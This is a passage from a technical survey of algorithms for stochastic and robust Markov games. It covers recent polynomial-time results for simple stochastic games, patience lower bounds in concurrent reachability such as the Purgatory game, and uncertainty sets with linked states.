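so $f$ moves this coordinate in the right direction. It may move the others the wrong way. For example, take $f(x_1,x_2)=(0.9x_2,\,0.9x_1)$, whose fixed point is $(0,0)$. At $x=(1,\,0.1)$ the result is $(0.09,\,0.9)$. The first coordinate correctly falls, but the second rises. Nothing in the result tells an observer which coordinate to believe.

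Chen, Li and Yannakakis showed in 2024 that about $d^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ evaluations are enough for accuracy $\varepsilon$, and later improved this to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The bottleneck was working out where to evaluate next, which took exponential time.

Soleymani and Farina enclose the fixed point in a box with equal sides and cut an eighth off every side in each round. For each coordinate, at least one of the two opposite faces is half a side length or more away from the fixed point, so that face can move inwards without passing it. After about 520 rounds, the side length is down to $2^{-100}$.

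The work lies in choosing a safe face for every coordinate at once. The algorithm first builds a very weak test, which is reliable only if the fixed point is extremely close to a face. To do this, it sorts the coordinates by side length and splits them into a narrow half and a wide half. It solves the problem for each half with the other half held at the centre of the box, and combines the two answers. Each of these problems has half as many coordinates, so the recursion is shallow. The algorithm then runs many weak tests and takes a majority vote, using boosting, a technique from machine learning that gives more weight to the cases that earlier tests got wrong. The total work is at most

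$$\Big(\log\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\Big)^{C\log^2 d}$$

for some constant $C$. Here $1-\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ appear only inside a logarithm, whereas in the bound for strategy iteration $1-\gamma$ was in the denominator. A discount factor exponentially close to 1 is therefore no longer an obstacle.

Soleymani and Farina noted that replacing this bound with a polynomial one would settle the complexity of Condon's games. In early November, *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* still listed that as a long-standing open question.

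### November 2026: polynomial time

The remaining step came from linear programming, for which OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm on 24 November. This resolved the main open problem that Khachiyan's method had left. An MDP, which has only one planner, can be written as a linear programme, so it has a strongly polynomial algorithm even when the discount factor is arbitrarily close to 1.

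Two-player games are not linear programmes, but Lu and colleagues adapted a search procedure from OpenAI's proof to handle them. The procedure uses an imaginary market to find a hidden point from answers in which only one coordinate is reliable, the same difficulty as above. It sets up a very large pool of experts, each with some wealth and a guess about a few of the fixed point's coordinates. It evaluates $f$ at points where the wealth-weighted guesses balance, then raises the wealth of experts whose guesses fit the answer and lowers that of the others.

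The updating rule never increases the experts' total wealth. Lu and colleagues show that if the procedure kept missing the fixed point, some expert with correct guesses would eventually have more wealth than all the experts combined, which is impossible. There are exponentially many experts, but those whose guesses lie in the same range behave identically, so a program can store them in polynomially many groups.

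The resulting lemma is that if $f$ never increases the largest coordinate difference between two points, one can find, in time polynomial in $d$ and $q$, a point that $f$ moves by at most $2^{-q}$. By the same proof, one can find the fixed point of a contraction with $\gamma=1-2^{-b}$ to within $2^{-q}$, in time polynomial in $d$, $b$ and $q$.

Lu and colleagues apply the lemma only to games without chance vertices, but it does not exclude them. Any simple stochastic game can be discounted with $\gamma=1-2^{-b}$, where $b$ is polynomial in the number of vertices and large enough that the values hardly change. The right-hand side of the discounted game's equation is a contraction, so by the lemma we can compute its fixed point to polynomially many digits, and rounding gives the exact values. Simple stochastic games are therefore solvable in polynomial time, and by Andersson and Miltersen's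 equivalences so are turn-based stochastic parity, mean-payoff and discounted games. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, likewise lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among the advances of that week.

The search makes a polynomial number of evaluations, but that number is on the order of $d^{60}$, so a game with only ten vertices could need $10^{60}$. The result settles a question about complexity classes, but strategy iteration and iteration from both sides remain the useful methods for actual models.

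### Few chance vertices

Lu and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the exact long-run average values and optimal strategies in strongly polynomial time when the number of chance vertices, $k$, is fixed. If $N$ is the number of vertices and edges together, plus 2, the algorithm takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

The argument starts with discounted games that have no chance vertices. The algorithm keeps a strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees, which gives a lower and an upper bound on every value. It then solves an auxiliary equation around the midpoint of the bounds, mainly using the market search. This gives both players better strategies and at least halves the largest gap between the bounds. The halving ends soon even if the rewards are huge, because the gap can take only certain sizes.

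Without chance, two fixed strategies lead the token along a path and then round a cycle, so every payoff is a sum of a few discounted rewards. The gap is a difference of two such sums. Suppose, for illustration, that every gap had the form $a+b\cdot10^{100}$, with whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between −10 and 10. Its size would then be either at most 10 or at least $10^{100}-10$. Lu and colleagues prove that the possible gaps always fall into polynomially many narrow bands of this kind. The gap can halve only polynomially many times within each band, and it cannot take values between bands, so it must be zero after polynomially many rounds.

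Next they bring back the chance vertices one at a time. They replace a chance vertex $c$ with a final vertex with an unknown payoff $x$, which leaves a game with one fewer chance vertex. Let $g(x)$ be the average value of $c$'s successors in that game, minus $x$. This function is strictly decreasing, and its only zero, $x^*$, is the true value of $c$.

The algorithm never searches for $x^*$ directly. It runs the solver for the smaller game with the symbol $x^*$ in place of a number, and interrupts it whenever it has to compare $x^*$ with some number $y$. The sign of $g(y)$ settles the comparison. Suppose that $c$ leads with probability 1/3 each to the target, to the trap and to a vertex where the maximiser can either return to $c$ or accept 0.6. (For simplicity there is no discounting in this example.) The solver needs to know whether $x^*$ exceeds 0.6. The test gives

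$$g(0.6)=\tfrac13+\tfrac13\cdot0.6-0.6\approx-0.07,$$

which is negative, so $x^*$ is below 0.6 and the maximiser should accept. It follows that $x^*=\tfrac13+\tfrac13\cdot0.6\approx0.53$.

Each comparison can require solving the smaller game completely, and the only limit on the number of comparisons is the running time of the solver for that game. Adding one chance vertex therefore roughly squares the running time, which doubles the exponent of $N$, and $k$ doublings produce the $2^k$ in the bound.

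The last step goes from discounted games to the long-run average. As in the proof of Liggett and Lippman's theorem, the ranking of strategies stops changing once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, and Lu and colleagues compute how close is enough. Even with one player and one chance vertex, $\gamma$ may have to be exponentially close to 1. Their solver for discounted games therefore needs a bound that does not depend on $\gamma$, which Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick's theorem does not give.

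For plain reachability, older methods are far faster when there are few chance vertices. Nothing is random between chance vertices, so each player cares about which one the token reaches next. Hugo Gimbert and Florian Horn used this in an algorithm that tries the possible rankings of the chance vertices by value. For fair coins, Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen reduced the number of steps to about $k2^k(k\log k+n)$ in 2012. With ten coins and 1,000 vertices, that is around ten million steps, while $N^{2^k}$ has an exponent of 1,024. The new theorem's advantage is that it covers arbitrary rewards, whereas earlier bounds for a fixed number of chance vertices grew with the size of the rewards and the denominators of the probabilities.

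With $k=0$, the theorem covers deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games and, through a known reduction, parity games. Simpler algorithms do not match it here either. Ian Post and Yinyu Ye had shown that the simplex method is strongly polynomial for a single planner in a deterministic model, whatever the discount factor. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proves that the corresponding two-player method, which changes one choice at a time and always takes the one with the largest apparent gain, is not strongly polynomial. Such bad cases may depend on exact input values, since *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives algorithms for the same games whose expected running time is polynomial once small random noise is added to the input.

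## Computing reachability values when players move at once, 1998 to 2026

The exact methods for turn-based games can finish by rounding, because fixing both sides' pure optimal strategies leaves a system of linear equations. When the players choose simultaneously, as a planner and nature do if nature can't see the planner's action, they usually have to randomise. The best probabilities depend on the value of continuing the game, which itself depends on those probabilities, so the equations are no longer linear.

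### A value with a square root in it

In a variant of hide-or-run, the snowball game, hiding is risky. If the runner hides while the thrower waits, a fair coin toss determines whether they play another round or the runner freezes and loses.

| | Wait | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | another round with probability 1/2, otherwise lost | gets home |
| Run | gets home | is hit |

Let $v$ be the value and $p$ the probability of running. Against a throw the runner gets home with probability $1-p$, and against waiting with probability $p+(1-p)v/2$. The best $p$ makes the two equal, and both are then equal to $v$. The first gives $p=1-v$, and putting this into the second gives

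$$v=1-v+\frac{v^2}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad v^2-4v+2=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad v=2-\sqrt2\approx0.586.$$

The other root is larger than 1. Every probability in the rules is 0, 1/2 or 1, yet both the value and the optimal probability of running, $\sqrt2-1$, are irrational. A program can still describe such a value as the root of a polynomial, but the polynomial may be large. Its degree is at most $m^n$ for $n$ states and $m$ actions per player, by a bound that Asadi and Chatterjee take from Miquel Oliu-Barton. For ten states and two actions per player, this bound is 1,024.

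### Surely, almost surely, or as nearly as one likes

Even when players move at once, it is easy to decide whether the value is 1. De Alfaro and colleagues distinguished three kinds of winning for this question in 1998. The maximiser wins surely if some strategy reaches the target in every possible play, almost surely if some strategy reaches it with probability 1, and limit-surely if for every $\varepsilon>0$ some strategy reaches it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Winning limit-surely is the same as having a value of 1.

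Their game left-or-right separates the first two. In each round, one player throws a snowball at one of two windows while the other stands behind one of them. A thrower with a fixed plan may miss forever, but one who tosses a coin to choose a window hits with probability 1/2 in each round, and so eventually hits with probability 1. The game hide-or-run separates the last two, since its value is 1 but no strategy attains it.

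The algorithm for sure winning starts from the target and works backwards. At each step it adds every state in which the maximiser has an action that leads into the current set whatever the minimiser and chance do, and it stops when there are no more states to add.

For almost-sure winning, the algorithm starts with all states and removes some of them.

1. Find the largest set of states outside the target in which the minimiser can keep play for ever, whichever of the remaining actions the maximiser uses.
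2. Delete those states and every maximiser's action that might lead to a deleted state. Delete any state that has no action left, and continue until no action carries this risk.
3. Go back to step 1 with what remains, and stop when there is nothing to delete.

In hide-or-run, the first pass deletes the state "hit" and the action "run", which might lead to it. The runner can now only hide, so the thrower can wait for ever, and the second pass deletes the hiding place. In left-or-right, neither window is safe against both throws, so the algorithm deletes nothing. From any state that remains, the maximiser wins almost surely by choosing uniformly among the remaining actions.

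The limit-sure algorithm has the same outline but allows a risky action if the maximiser can play it rarely enough. It checks whether the maximiser can make the ratio of the chance of progress to the chance of a fatal mistake in one round arbitrarily large, whatever the minimiser does. If the thrower waits, a runner who runs with probability $p$ makes progress with probability $p$ at no risk. If the thrower throws, the runner makes progress with probability $1-p$ at a risk of $p$. This ratio grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, so hide-or-run passes the test. In the version with the coin, waiting exposes the runner to a risk of $(1-p)/2$ for progress of only $p$, so a small $p$ no longer helps.

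| | Running time in the size of the game | Rounds needed to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Surely | linear | at most the number of states |
| Almost surely | quadratic | no fixed limit, but a finite average |
| Limit-surely | quadratic | no limit, even on average |

All three algorithms consider only which transitions are possible and ignore their probabilities. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that the second and third kinds of winning coincide in turn-based games.

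The thrower, who is the minimiser, has to count rounds to keep the runner from winning with probability 1. A thrower who throws with the same positive probability in every round loses almost surely to a runner who always hides, and one who never throws loses to a runner who runs. Throwing in round $n$ with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$ works against both. If the runner only hides, the thrower keeps the snowball for ever, and so prevents a win, with probability about 0.58. If the runner runs, the thrower has some chance of throwing in that round.

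### Dante in Purgatory

Everett called the inverse of the smallest positive probability that a stationary strategy uses its patience. A pure strategy has patience 1, and winning hide-or-run with probability $1-\varepsilon$ takes patience of only about $1/\varepsilon$. In 2009 Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen showed, in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, that the patience needed grows doubly exponentially as copies of the game are stacked.

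Dante enters Purgatory at the first of seven terraces. Each day Lucifer hides a penny, heads or tails up, and Dante guesses which.

| | Lucifer hides tails | Lucifer hides heads |
|---|---|---|
| Dante guesses tails | up one terrace | lost for ever |
| Dante guesses heads | back to terrace 1 | up one terrace |

Paradise is the next step up from the seventh terrace. Guessing tails corresponds to running and guessing heads to hiding, except that a wrong guess of heads sends Dante back to the first terrace. The value is 1 on every terrace, and the limit-sure algorithm determines this almost immediately.

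Suppose Dante accepts a total risk of $\varepsilon$. On the last terrace he can guess tails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, since Lucifer may hide heads there. If Lucifer hides tails instead, Dante gets through only about once in $1/\varepsilon$ attempts, and each failure sends him back to the bottom. He therefore climbs about $1/\varepsilon$ times, so each climb may carry a risk of only about $\varepsilon^2$. The same reasoning gives $\varepsilon^4$ one terrace down, then $\varepsilon^8$, and so on. With $n$ terraces, the strategy that Hansen and colleagues construct guesses tails on the first terrace with probability $\varepsilon^{2^{n-1}}$. For $n=7$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$ this is $4^{-64}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$.

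No strategy does much better. For $\varepsilon<1/2$, winning with probability $1-\varepsilon$ requires some positive probability no larger than

$$\Big(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)^{2^{n-2}},$$

which for seven terraces and $\varepsilon=1/4$ is $12^{-32}$, about $3\times10^{-35}$. The patience is doubly exponential, because $n$ sits in the exponent of an exponent.

Dante can't get out much sooner by watching Lucifer and adapting. A play much shorter than the patience rarely contains one of the very improbable guesses, so if Dante often won quickly, he could drop those guesses and still win nearly as often, which would contradict the bound. Hansen and colleagues calculate that if Dante is to escape with probability 3/4, Lucifer can make his expected stay at least $2\times10^{25}$ years. As a practical alternative, they suggest tossing a fair coin every day, which gets Dante out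 within a week with probability 1/128.

Purgatory is close to the worst case. For games with $N$ non-terminal positions and $m$ actions per player, *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (2012) implies that patience of $(1/\varepsilon)^{m^{O(N)}}$ is always enough. Although the minimiser has an exactly optimal strategy, *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) proves that the minimiser can also need doubly exponential patience.

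### A hundred million rounds

Round $t$ of value iteration, started from 0, gives exactly the value of the game in which the maximiser must win within $t$ steps. If near-optimal strategies need enormous patience, quick wins are rare, so the computed values stay low for an enormous number of rounds.

Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, analysed a more general Purgatory in which Lucifer hides a number from 1 to $m$. A correct guess moves Dante up, a guess that is too low sends him back to the start, and a guess that is too high loses. Value iteration and strategy iteration both need $2^{m^{\Theta(N)}}$ rounds in the worst case to get a useful approximation, where $\Theta(N)$ stands for a quantity proportional to $N$. Even with one terrace and ten numbers to choose from, value iteration needs more than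 $3\times10^{16}$ rounds to get within 0.01 of the value.

They also ran strategy iteration on the original seven terraces. In each round, Dante's strategy on each terrace becomes the optimal mixture for a matrix game, rather than a switch from one pure choice to another.

| Rounds | Computed value of the first terrace (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.134 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.194 |
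| 100,000,000 | 0.248 |

Then the computer's arithmetic ran out of precision. A strategy that guarantees more than 0.9 needs probabilities with roughly 64 decimal digits. Value iteration would have done no better, since its estimate after any number of rounds is never higher than that of strategy iteration.

These low numbers are still valid guarantees for a planner, but they may be too low to be useful. In 2025 Marta Grobelna, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger published a sound stopping rule for value iteration on these games, but it can't remove the delay in Purgatory.

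### The claim of 2004

One might avoid the slow iteration by guessing a good strategy and checking it, as with Condon's certificates for turn-based games. In 2004 Krishnendu Chatterjee, Rupak Majumdar and Marcin Jurdziński claimed that this works for simultaneous moves if some error is allowed. They considered the gap problem, which is to distinguish a value of at least $\alpha+\varepsilon$ from one of at most $\alpha-\varepsilon$, with either answer accepted for values in between. They claimed that for any fixed $\varepsilon$ this problem is in both NP and coNP.

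The error in the proof concerned Lipschitz continuity, the property that a small change in the probabilities changes the outcome at most in proportion. This property fails badly in hide-or-run. A runner who runs with probability $10^{-40}$ gets home almost certainly, but if a program rounds that probability to 0, a thrower who waits is certain to win. Purgatory then ruled out a simple repair, because with 100 terraces and $\varepsilon=1/4$, the smallest probability in the certificate starts with more than $10^{29}$ zeros after the decimal point, so nobody could write the certificate out as ordinary fractions or decimals.

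In *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Etessami and Yannakakis (2008) pointed out the error and showed why deciding exactly whether the value reaches a given threshold is harder still. They reduced the square-root-sum problem (SQRT-SUM) to this question. SQRT-SUM is the problem of deciding, given whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $k$, whether $\sqrt{a_1}+\dots+\sqrt{a_n}$ is greater than $k$. The sum may be extremely close to $k$, and nobody knows whether polynomially many digits are always enough to compare them. Whether the problem is even in NP has been open for decades.

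In their construction, chance first picks one of $n$ small games, and the value of the $i$-th contains $\sqrt{a_i}$, much as the coin version of hide-or-run contains $\sqrt2$. The value of the whole game is

$$V=D+E\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{a_i}$$

with constants $D$ and $E$ that a program can compute, so comparing $V$ with $D+Ek$ answers the question. *Beyond Optimality* (2026), which reuses the construction, notes that play in these games ends with probability 1 whatever the players do. The difficulty therefore comes from the arithmetic of randomised play, and would remain if endless play were impossible.

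Approximation avoids this obstacle, but it still requires a short way to write down a strategy. In 2013, Søren Frederiksen and Peter Bro Miltersen wrote the probabilities in floating point, as $m\cdot2^x$ with the exponent $x$ in binary, so that $2^{-2^{100}}$ takes only about a hundred digits. Written this way, near-optimal strategies have polynomial size. Checking a strategy still required comparing the opponent's possible replies, so they used an NP oracle, an imagined device that answers any NP question in one step. This put approximation in TFNP[NP]. TFNP is the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and [NP] means that the checking program can use the oracle.

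### Getting rid of the oracle

In November 2026, Asadi and Chatterjee removed the need for the oracle. They showed that approximation is in TFNP and that the gap problem is in NP and coNP, even when $\varepsilon$ is part of the input. Their proof confirms the 2004 statement and also covers long-run averages and parity objectives.

They first replace the objective by a discounted one with $\gamma=1-2^{-2^B}$, where $B$ is polynomial in the size of the input. They then need exact arithmetic with such numbers. Floating point can't provide this, because $2^{-1}$ and $2^{-2^n}$ both have short floating-point representations but their difference has about $2^n$ binary digits. So they write each number as a sum or difference of polynomially many powers of 2 and keep the terms separate. A program can add, subtract, multiply and compare these sums exactly in polynomial time. To compare two of them,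 it subtracts one from the other, merges terms with equal exponents, and checks the sign of the largest remaining term.

The certificate contains a strategy for each player. Fixing either strategy leaves the other player an MDP, and for each MDP the certificate gives a list $L$ of lower bounds and a list $U$ of upper bounds on the values. The checker applies the MDP's equation once to each list. If no number in $L$ falls, further applications can't lower any either, and since they converge to the true values, the lower bounds are correct. Likewise, the upper bounds are correct if no number in $U$ rises. The checker therefore doesn't need to search through the opponent's replies. If the lower and upper bounds are also close together and the intervals for the two MDPs overlap, both strategies are near-optimal.

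The hard part is showing that short lists with this property exist. The true values pass the test, but a value such as 1/3 is not a finite sum of powers of 2, and plain rounding can fail. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to states worth 1/3 and 2/3, so it is worth 1/2 (ignoring the tiny discount). Rounding down to multiples of 1/4 turns the successors into 1/4 and 1/2 but leaves the state at 1/2. The state's number would then fall from 1/2 to the successors' average of 3/8, and the checker would reject the list. Lowering the whole list by a constant $c$ gains a margin of only $(1-\gamma)c$, which is doubly exponentially small.

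Asadi and Chatterjee instead take $L(s)=f(v(s))$, where $f$ is an increasing convex function that lies slightly below its argument. For a state whose value is an average of its successors' values with weights $p(s')$,

$$f(v(s))=f\Big(\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')\Big)\le\sum_{s'}p(s')f(v(s')),$$

because a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The bound at $s$ therefore can't fall, however close together the values are. To build $f$, they sort the distinct values and shrink each gap between neighbours slightly, the lower gaps more than the upper ones, which makes $f$ convex. They then keep only the leading binary digits of each gap. Each bound is a sum of at most $n+1$ of these shortened gaps, so it is short too.

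A certificate that a program can check quickly may still be hard to find. The market search that solves turn-based games in polynomial time also applies to discounted games with simultaneous moves, because Shapley's equation is a contraction and a program can evaluate it by solving one linear programme per state. But if $\gamma=1-2^{-b}$, the running time grows with $b$, which can be exponentially large for reachability. With a smaller $b$ in Purgatory, Lucifer could delay Dante until discounting had removed nearly all of the payoff. It is still an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate these reachability values.

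### The exact question

For the exact question, Asadi and Chatterjee strengthened the lower bound from square-root sums to PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether the last number computed by a short program is positive. The program starts from 0 and 1, and each line adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. Repeated squaring can give the last number exponentially many digits, so simply running the program can take too long.

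Their reduction makes a game do the arithmetic. A state with value $v$ stands for the number $2v-1$, which lies between −1 and 1. Swapping the players' roles changes its sign, and a coin toss between two states averages their numbers. For multiplication, they build a state from two others that stand for $x$ and $y$, with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}\frac34+\frac{x-y}{8} & \frac14+\frac{x+y}{8}\\[2pt] \frac14-\frac{x+y}{8} & \frac34-\frac{x-y}{8}\end{pmatrix}.$$

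A maximiser who plays the top row with probability $\frac12+\frac y4$ gets $\frac12+\frac{xy}{16}$ against either column, and the minimiser can hold the payoff to the same amount. The new state therefore stands for $xy/8$. Since the program's integers may be far larger than 1, each line gets two states, and its integer is the ratio of the numbers they stand for. The final comparison is between a value and 1/2, which may differ by a doubly exponentially small amount, but solving the gap problem never requires resolving such a difference.

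Asadi and Chatterjee give an upper bound by placing the exact question in both $\exists\mathbb R$ and its complement class. The existential theory of the reals, $\exists\mathbb R$, contains the problems that reduce to asking whether some real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities. It contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the earlier bound for long-run averages. For the exact question, the unknown numbers are a strategy and a list of bounds like those in the certificate above, but they need not have a short written form. Two preprints of October 2026, one by Alex Meiburg and one by OpenAI, offer proofs that $\exists\mathbb R$ lies in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes built on counting the solutions of NP problems. Asadi and Chatterjee note that, if these proofs hold, the exact question also lies in the counting hierarchy, as PosSLP is already known to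 do.

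## When nature's choices are tied together, 2012 to 2026

An (s,a)-rectangular nature can make every estimate wrong in the most harmful direction at once. In the two-road example, it blocks both roads, although the planner knows that one is open. Real errors often exclude one another like this, share a cause, or are unlikely to all be large together. Since 2012, researchers have looked for uncertainty sets that account for these dependencies and still let a planner compute a good strategy.

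### One budget for each state

Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem gave the standard answer in 2013. They call an uncertainty set s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_s.$$

A member of $\mathcal P_s$ contains one distribution for each action available in $s$. Nature's choice in one state still doesn't restrict its choice in another, but its choices for different actions in the same state may now depend on each other.

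A typical set gives nature a budget for each state, which limits the total deviation from the estimates across actions. Suppose three actions have estimated success probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and nature can lower them by 0.2 in total. If the planner always takes the first action, nature can lower its success probability to 0.5. If the planner tosses a fair coin between the first two, the average estimate is 0.65 and nature can lower it by only 0.1, so the planner is guaranteed 0.55. The planner can't guarantee more, because nature can lower both actions to 0.55, using 0.15 + 0.05 of its budget. An (s,a)-rectangular nature that could lower each action by 0.2 would hold the planner to 0.5.

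*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) formulates nature's problem as finding the lowest level $B$ such that nature can bring every action's payoff down to $B$ or less within the budget. The solution also gives the planner's probabilities, which are the multipliers on the actions' constraints. An action that was already below $B$, like the third one here, gets probability 0.

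### A coin toss at every visit

In the repeated version of the two roads, each action leads from the start to either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward 0. Both states lead back to the start. One action reaches the good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, where nature picks $p$ between 0 and 1.

| Action | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| First | $p$ | $1-p$ |
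| Second | $1-p$ | $p$ |

As on a single trip, nature can hold every pure stationary strategy to 0, while a planner who tosses a fair coin at each visit reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. With $\gamma=0.9$, the guarantee $v$ satisfies $v=0.9\cdot\tfrac12+0.81v$, so

$$v=\frac{0.45}{0.19}\approx2.37.$$

The general equation for s-rectangular sets has the same structure:

$$v(s)=\max_{x}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a x(a)\sum_{s'}P(a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

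Here $x$ ranges over all ways of randomising among the actions. Nature's choice can depend on $x$ but not on the action that the planner then draws from it. The right-hand side is again a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed that if each $\mathcal P_s$ is closed, bounded and convex (meaning it contains all mixtures of its members), the planner has a stationary optimal strategy, though that strategy may have to randomise.

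The less freedom nature has, the less the planner may need to randomise. Grand-Clément proves that the planner never needs to mix more than $d+1$ actions in a state whose set $\mathcal P_s$ has dimension $d$. In the swapping example, nature controls a single number, so mixing two actions would be enough even if a hundred were available.

### Nature moves at the same moment

If nature chooses without seeing the planner's action, the two sides in effect move at the same time, as in Shapley's original game. The match is exact when $\mathcal P_s$ is a polytope, with the planner's actions as the rows of the matrix game at $s$ and the corner points of $\mathcal P_s$ as the columns. In the swapping example, the corners are $p=0$ and $p=1$, and the choice at the start is the matrix game of the two roads. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) uses the corners in this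 way to give nature a finite list of actions.

If the set is convex, nature doesn't need to randomise, because a random choice between corners has the same effect as the corresponding mixture, which is also in the set. In the example, nature's optimal choice is $p=1/2$. Some corner is always a best reply to one known stationary strategy, but here neither corner works against every strategy.

A static nature limited to the two corners has to commit to one of them, which is why a planner with memory could guarantee about 4.29. If nature can also choose $p=1/2$, that choice leaves the planner nothing useful to learn, and every strategy earns 2.37 against it.

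A dynamic nature can hold the planner to 2.37 using only the two corners of the interval, because before each trip it can choose whichever corner is worse given the planner's current probabilities. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that static and history-dependent natures are equally harmful for convex s-rectangular sets and discounted payoffs. They also show that s-rectangular models can behave quite differently under long-run averages.

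Simultaneous moves bring back irrational numbers. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, the discount factor is 1/2 and the planner wants to get from the start to a final state that pays 1 per step. The first action gets there with probability $p$. The second gets there with probability $1-p$ and pays an extra 1 when it does. After a failure the planner stays at the start and gets nothing for that step. If the planner takes the first action with probability $x$, nature's best reply is $p=0$ or $p=1$, and the guarantee is

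$$\min\Big\{\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x},\ \frac{2x}{1+x}\Big\}.$$

The two terms are equal at $x=\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$, where the planner gets about 0.85. With (s,a)-rectangular polytopes and rational data, some optimal strategy is pure and the value is rational.

### Links between states

An s-rectangular set cannot express a link between states, such as one unknown quantity that matters in several of them. With such links, computing the worst case can be hard even when the planner's strategy is fixed. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a directed graph has a round trip that visits every vertex exactly once.

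In one example, the states are the $n$ vertices of a graph and the planner has only one action. The planner starts at a vertex $s_0$ and receives 1 each time play is there. Nature assigns a probability to every edge. The probabilities out of each vertex must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities into each vertex. The second condition links nature's choices at different states. It also makes play spend equal time at all the vertices it keeps visiting, so the time $\tau$ between visits to $s_0$ is at most $n$ on average.

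Nature wants these gaps to be long. Since $\gamma^\tau$ is a convex function of $\tau$, the payoff satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1-\mathbb E[\gamma^{\tau}]}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\mathbb E[\tau]}}\ \ge\ \frac1{1-\gamma^{n}}.$$

The payoff equals the right-hand side only if every gap is exactly $n$ steps long. Nature's matrix is a mixture of permutations of the vertices, and if every gap has length $n$, each permutation must be a single cycle through the whole graph. So nature can reach the bound if and only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. With four vertices and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is about 2.91, whereas a graph of two separate two-vertex loops gives 5.26. Without the condition on incoming probabilities, the set would be rectangular and nature's problem would be an ordinary MDP.

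Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem had already proved a hardness result of this kind for convex polytopes. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) uses it to show that, unless P = NP, no algorithm computes a strategy's worst case to within $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in the input size and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

### No single strategy for every start

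When nature's choices are linked across states, the best action in one state can depend on which other states play could have started in. The following game, slightly simplified from Grand-Clément's notes, lasts one step and begins in state A or state B. The payoffs depend on a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and nature must pick the same $p$ for both states. In A the planner has no choice and gets $1-p$. In B the planner can decline and get 0, or bet and get $2p-1$.

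If play is certain to begin in B, the planner should decline, since nature would set $p=0$ and the bet would lose 1. Now let a fair coin decide between A and B, and suppose the planner bets with probability $z$ in B. The expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-p)+z(2p-1)\big].$$

At $z=1/2$ the payoff is 1/4 for every $p$. Nature sets $p=1$ when $z=0$ and $p=0$ when $z=1$, and the payoff is 0 in both cases. The bet is worth making half the time because its payoff is high when $p$ is high, which is when A's payoff is low.

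No strategy is optimal for both starts. Memory cannot help, because a planner in B has seen nothing else. A planner who recalculated the worst case on arriving in B would also drop the bet, abandoning the plan that was best beforehand. Bellman's equation does not account for this, because it computes the best continuation from each state separately. Iyengar's urn has the same structure.

### Learning from a shared probability

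In the swapping example, making the set convex by adding the points between its two corners made memory useless. Convexity is no longer enough when there are links between states. Grand-Clément shows this with two states, 0 and 1. The next state is 0 with probability $p$, whatever the current state and action, and the planner can guess "stay" or "move".

| Guess | Play stays | Play moves |
|---|---|---|
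| Stay | 0 | −1 |
| Move | −1 | 1 |

In state 0, nature's best choice is $p=2/3$, which makes both guesses worth −1/3. In state 1 it is $p=1/3$, for the same reason. Nature must use the same $p$ in both states, but a stationary planner cannot exploit this. The best stationary strategy guesses "stay" with probability 2/3 and loses 1/3 per step, a discounted total of 3.33 at $\gamma=0.9$.

A planner with memory can do the same for two steps and then use the state it saw at time 1 as evidence about $p$. If it saw state 0, it bets from then on that the next state will be 0, and otherwise that it will be 1. From the third step on, the expected loss is $p(1-p)$ per step, which is at most 1/4, and the total loss is at most 2.66. This planner uses only one observation, and a patient planner would gain from watching for longer, because one who knew $p$ exactly would lose at most 1/9 per step in the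 long run.

### Limiting the number of deviations

Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu took a different approach in 2012, in a model they named "lightning does not strike twice". Nature normally has to use the estimated probabilities $\hat P$, and may deviate from them at most $k$ times during a play. The planner sees each deviation after it happens, so both sides know how many are left. With $j$ deviations left, the value satisfies

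$$v_j(s)=\max_a\min\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\big[r+\gamma v_j(s')\big],\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r+\gamma v_{j-1}(s')\big]\Big\}$$

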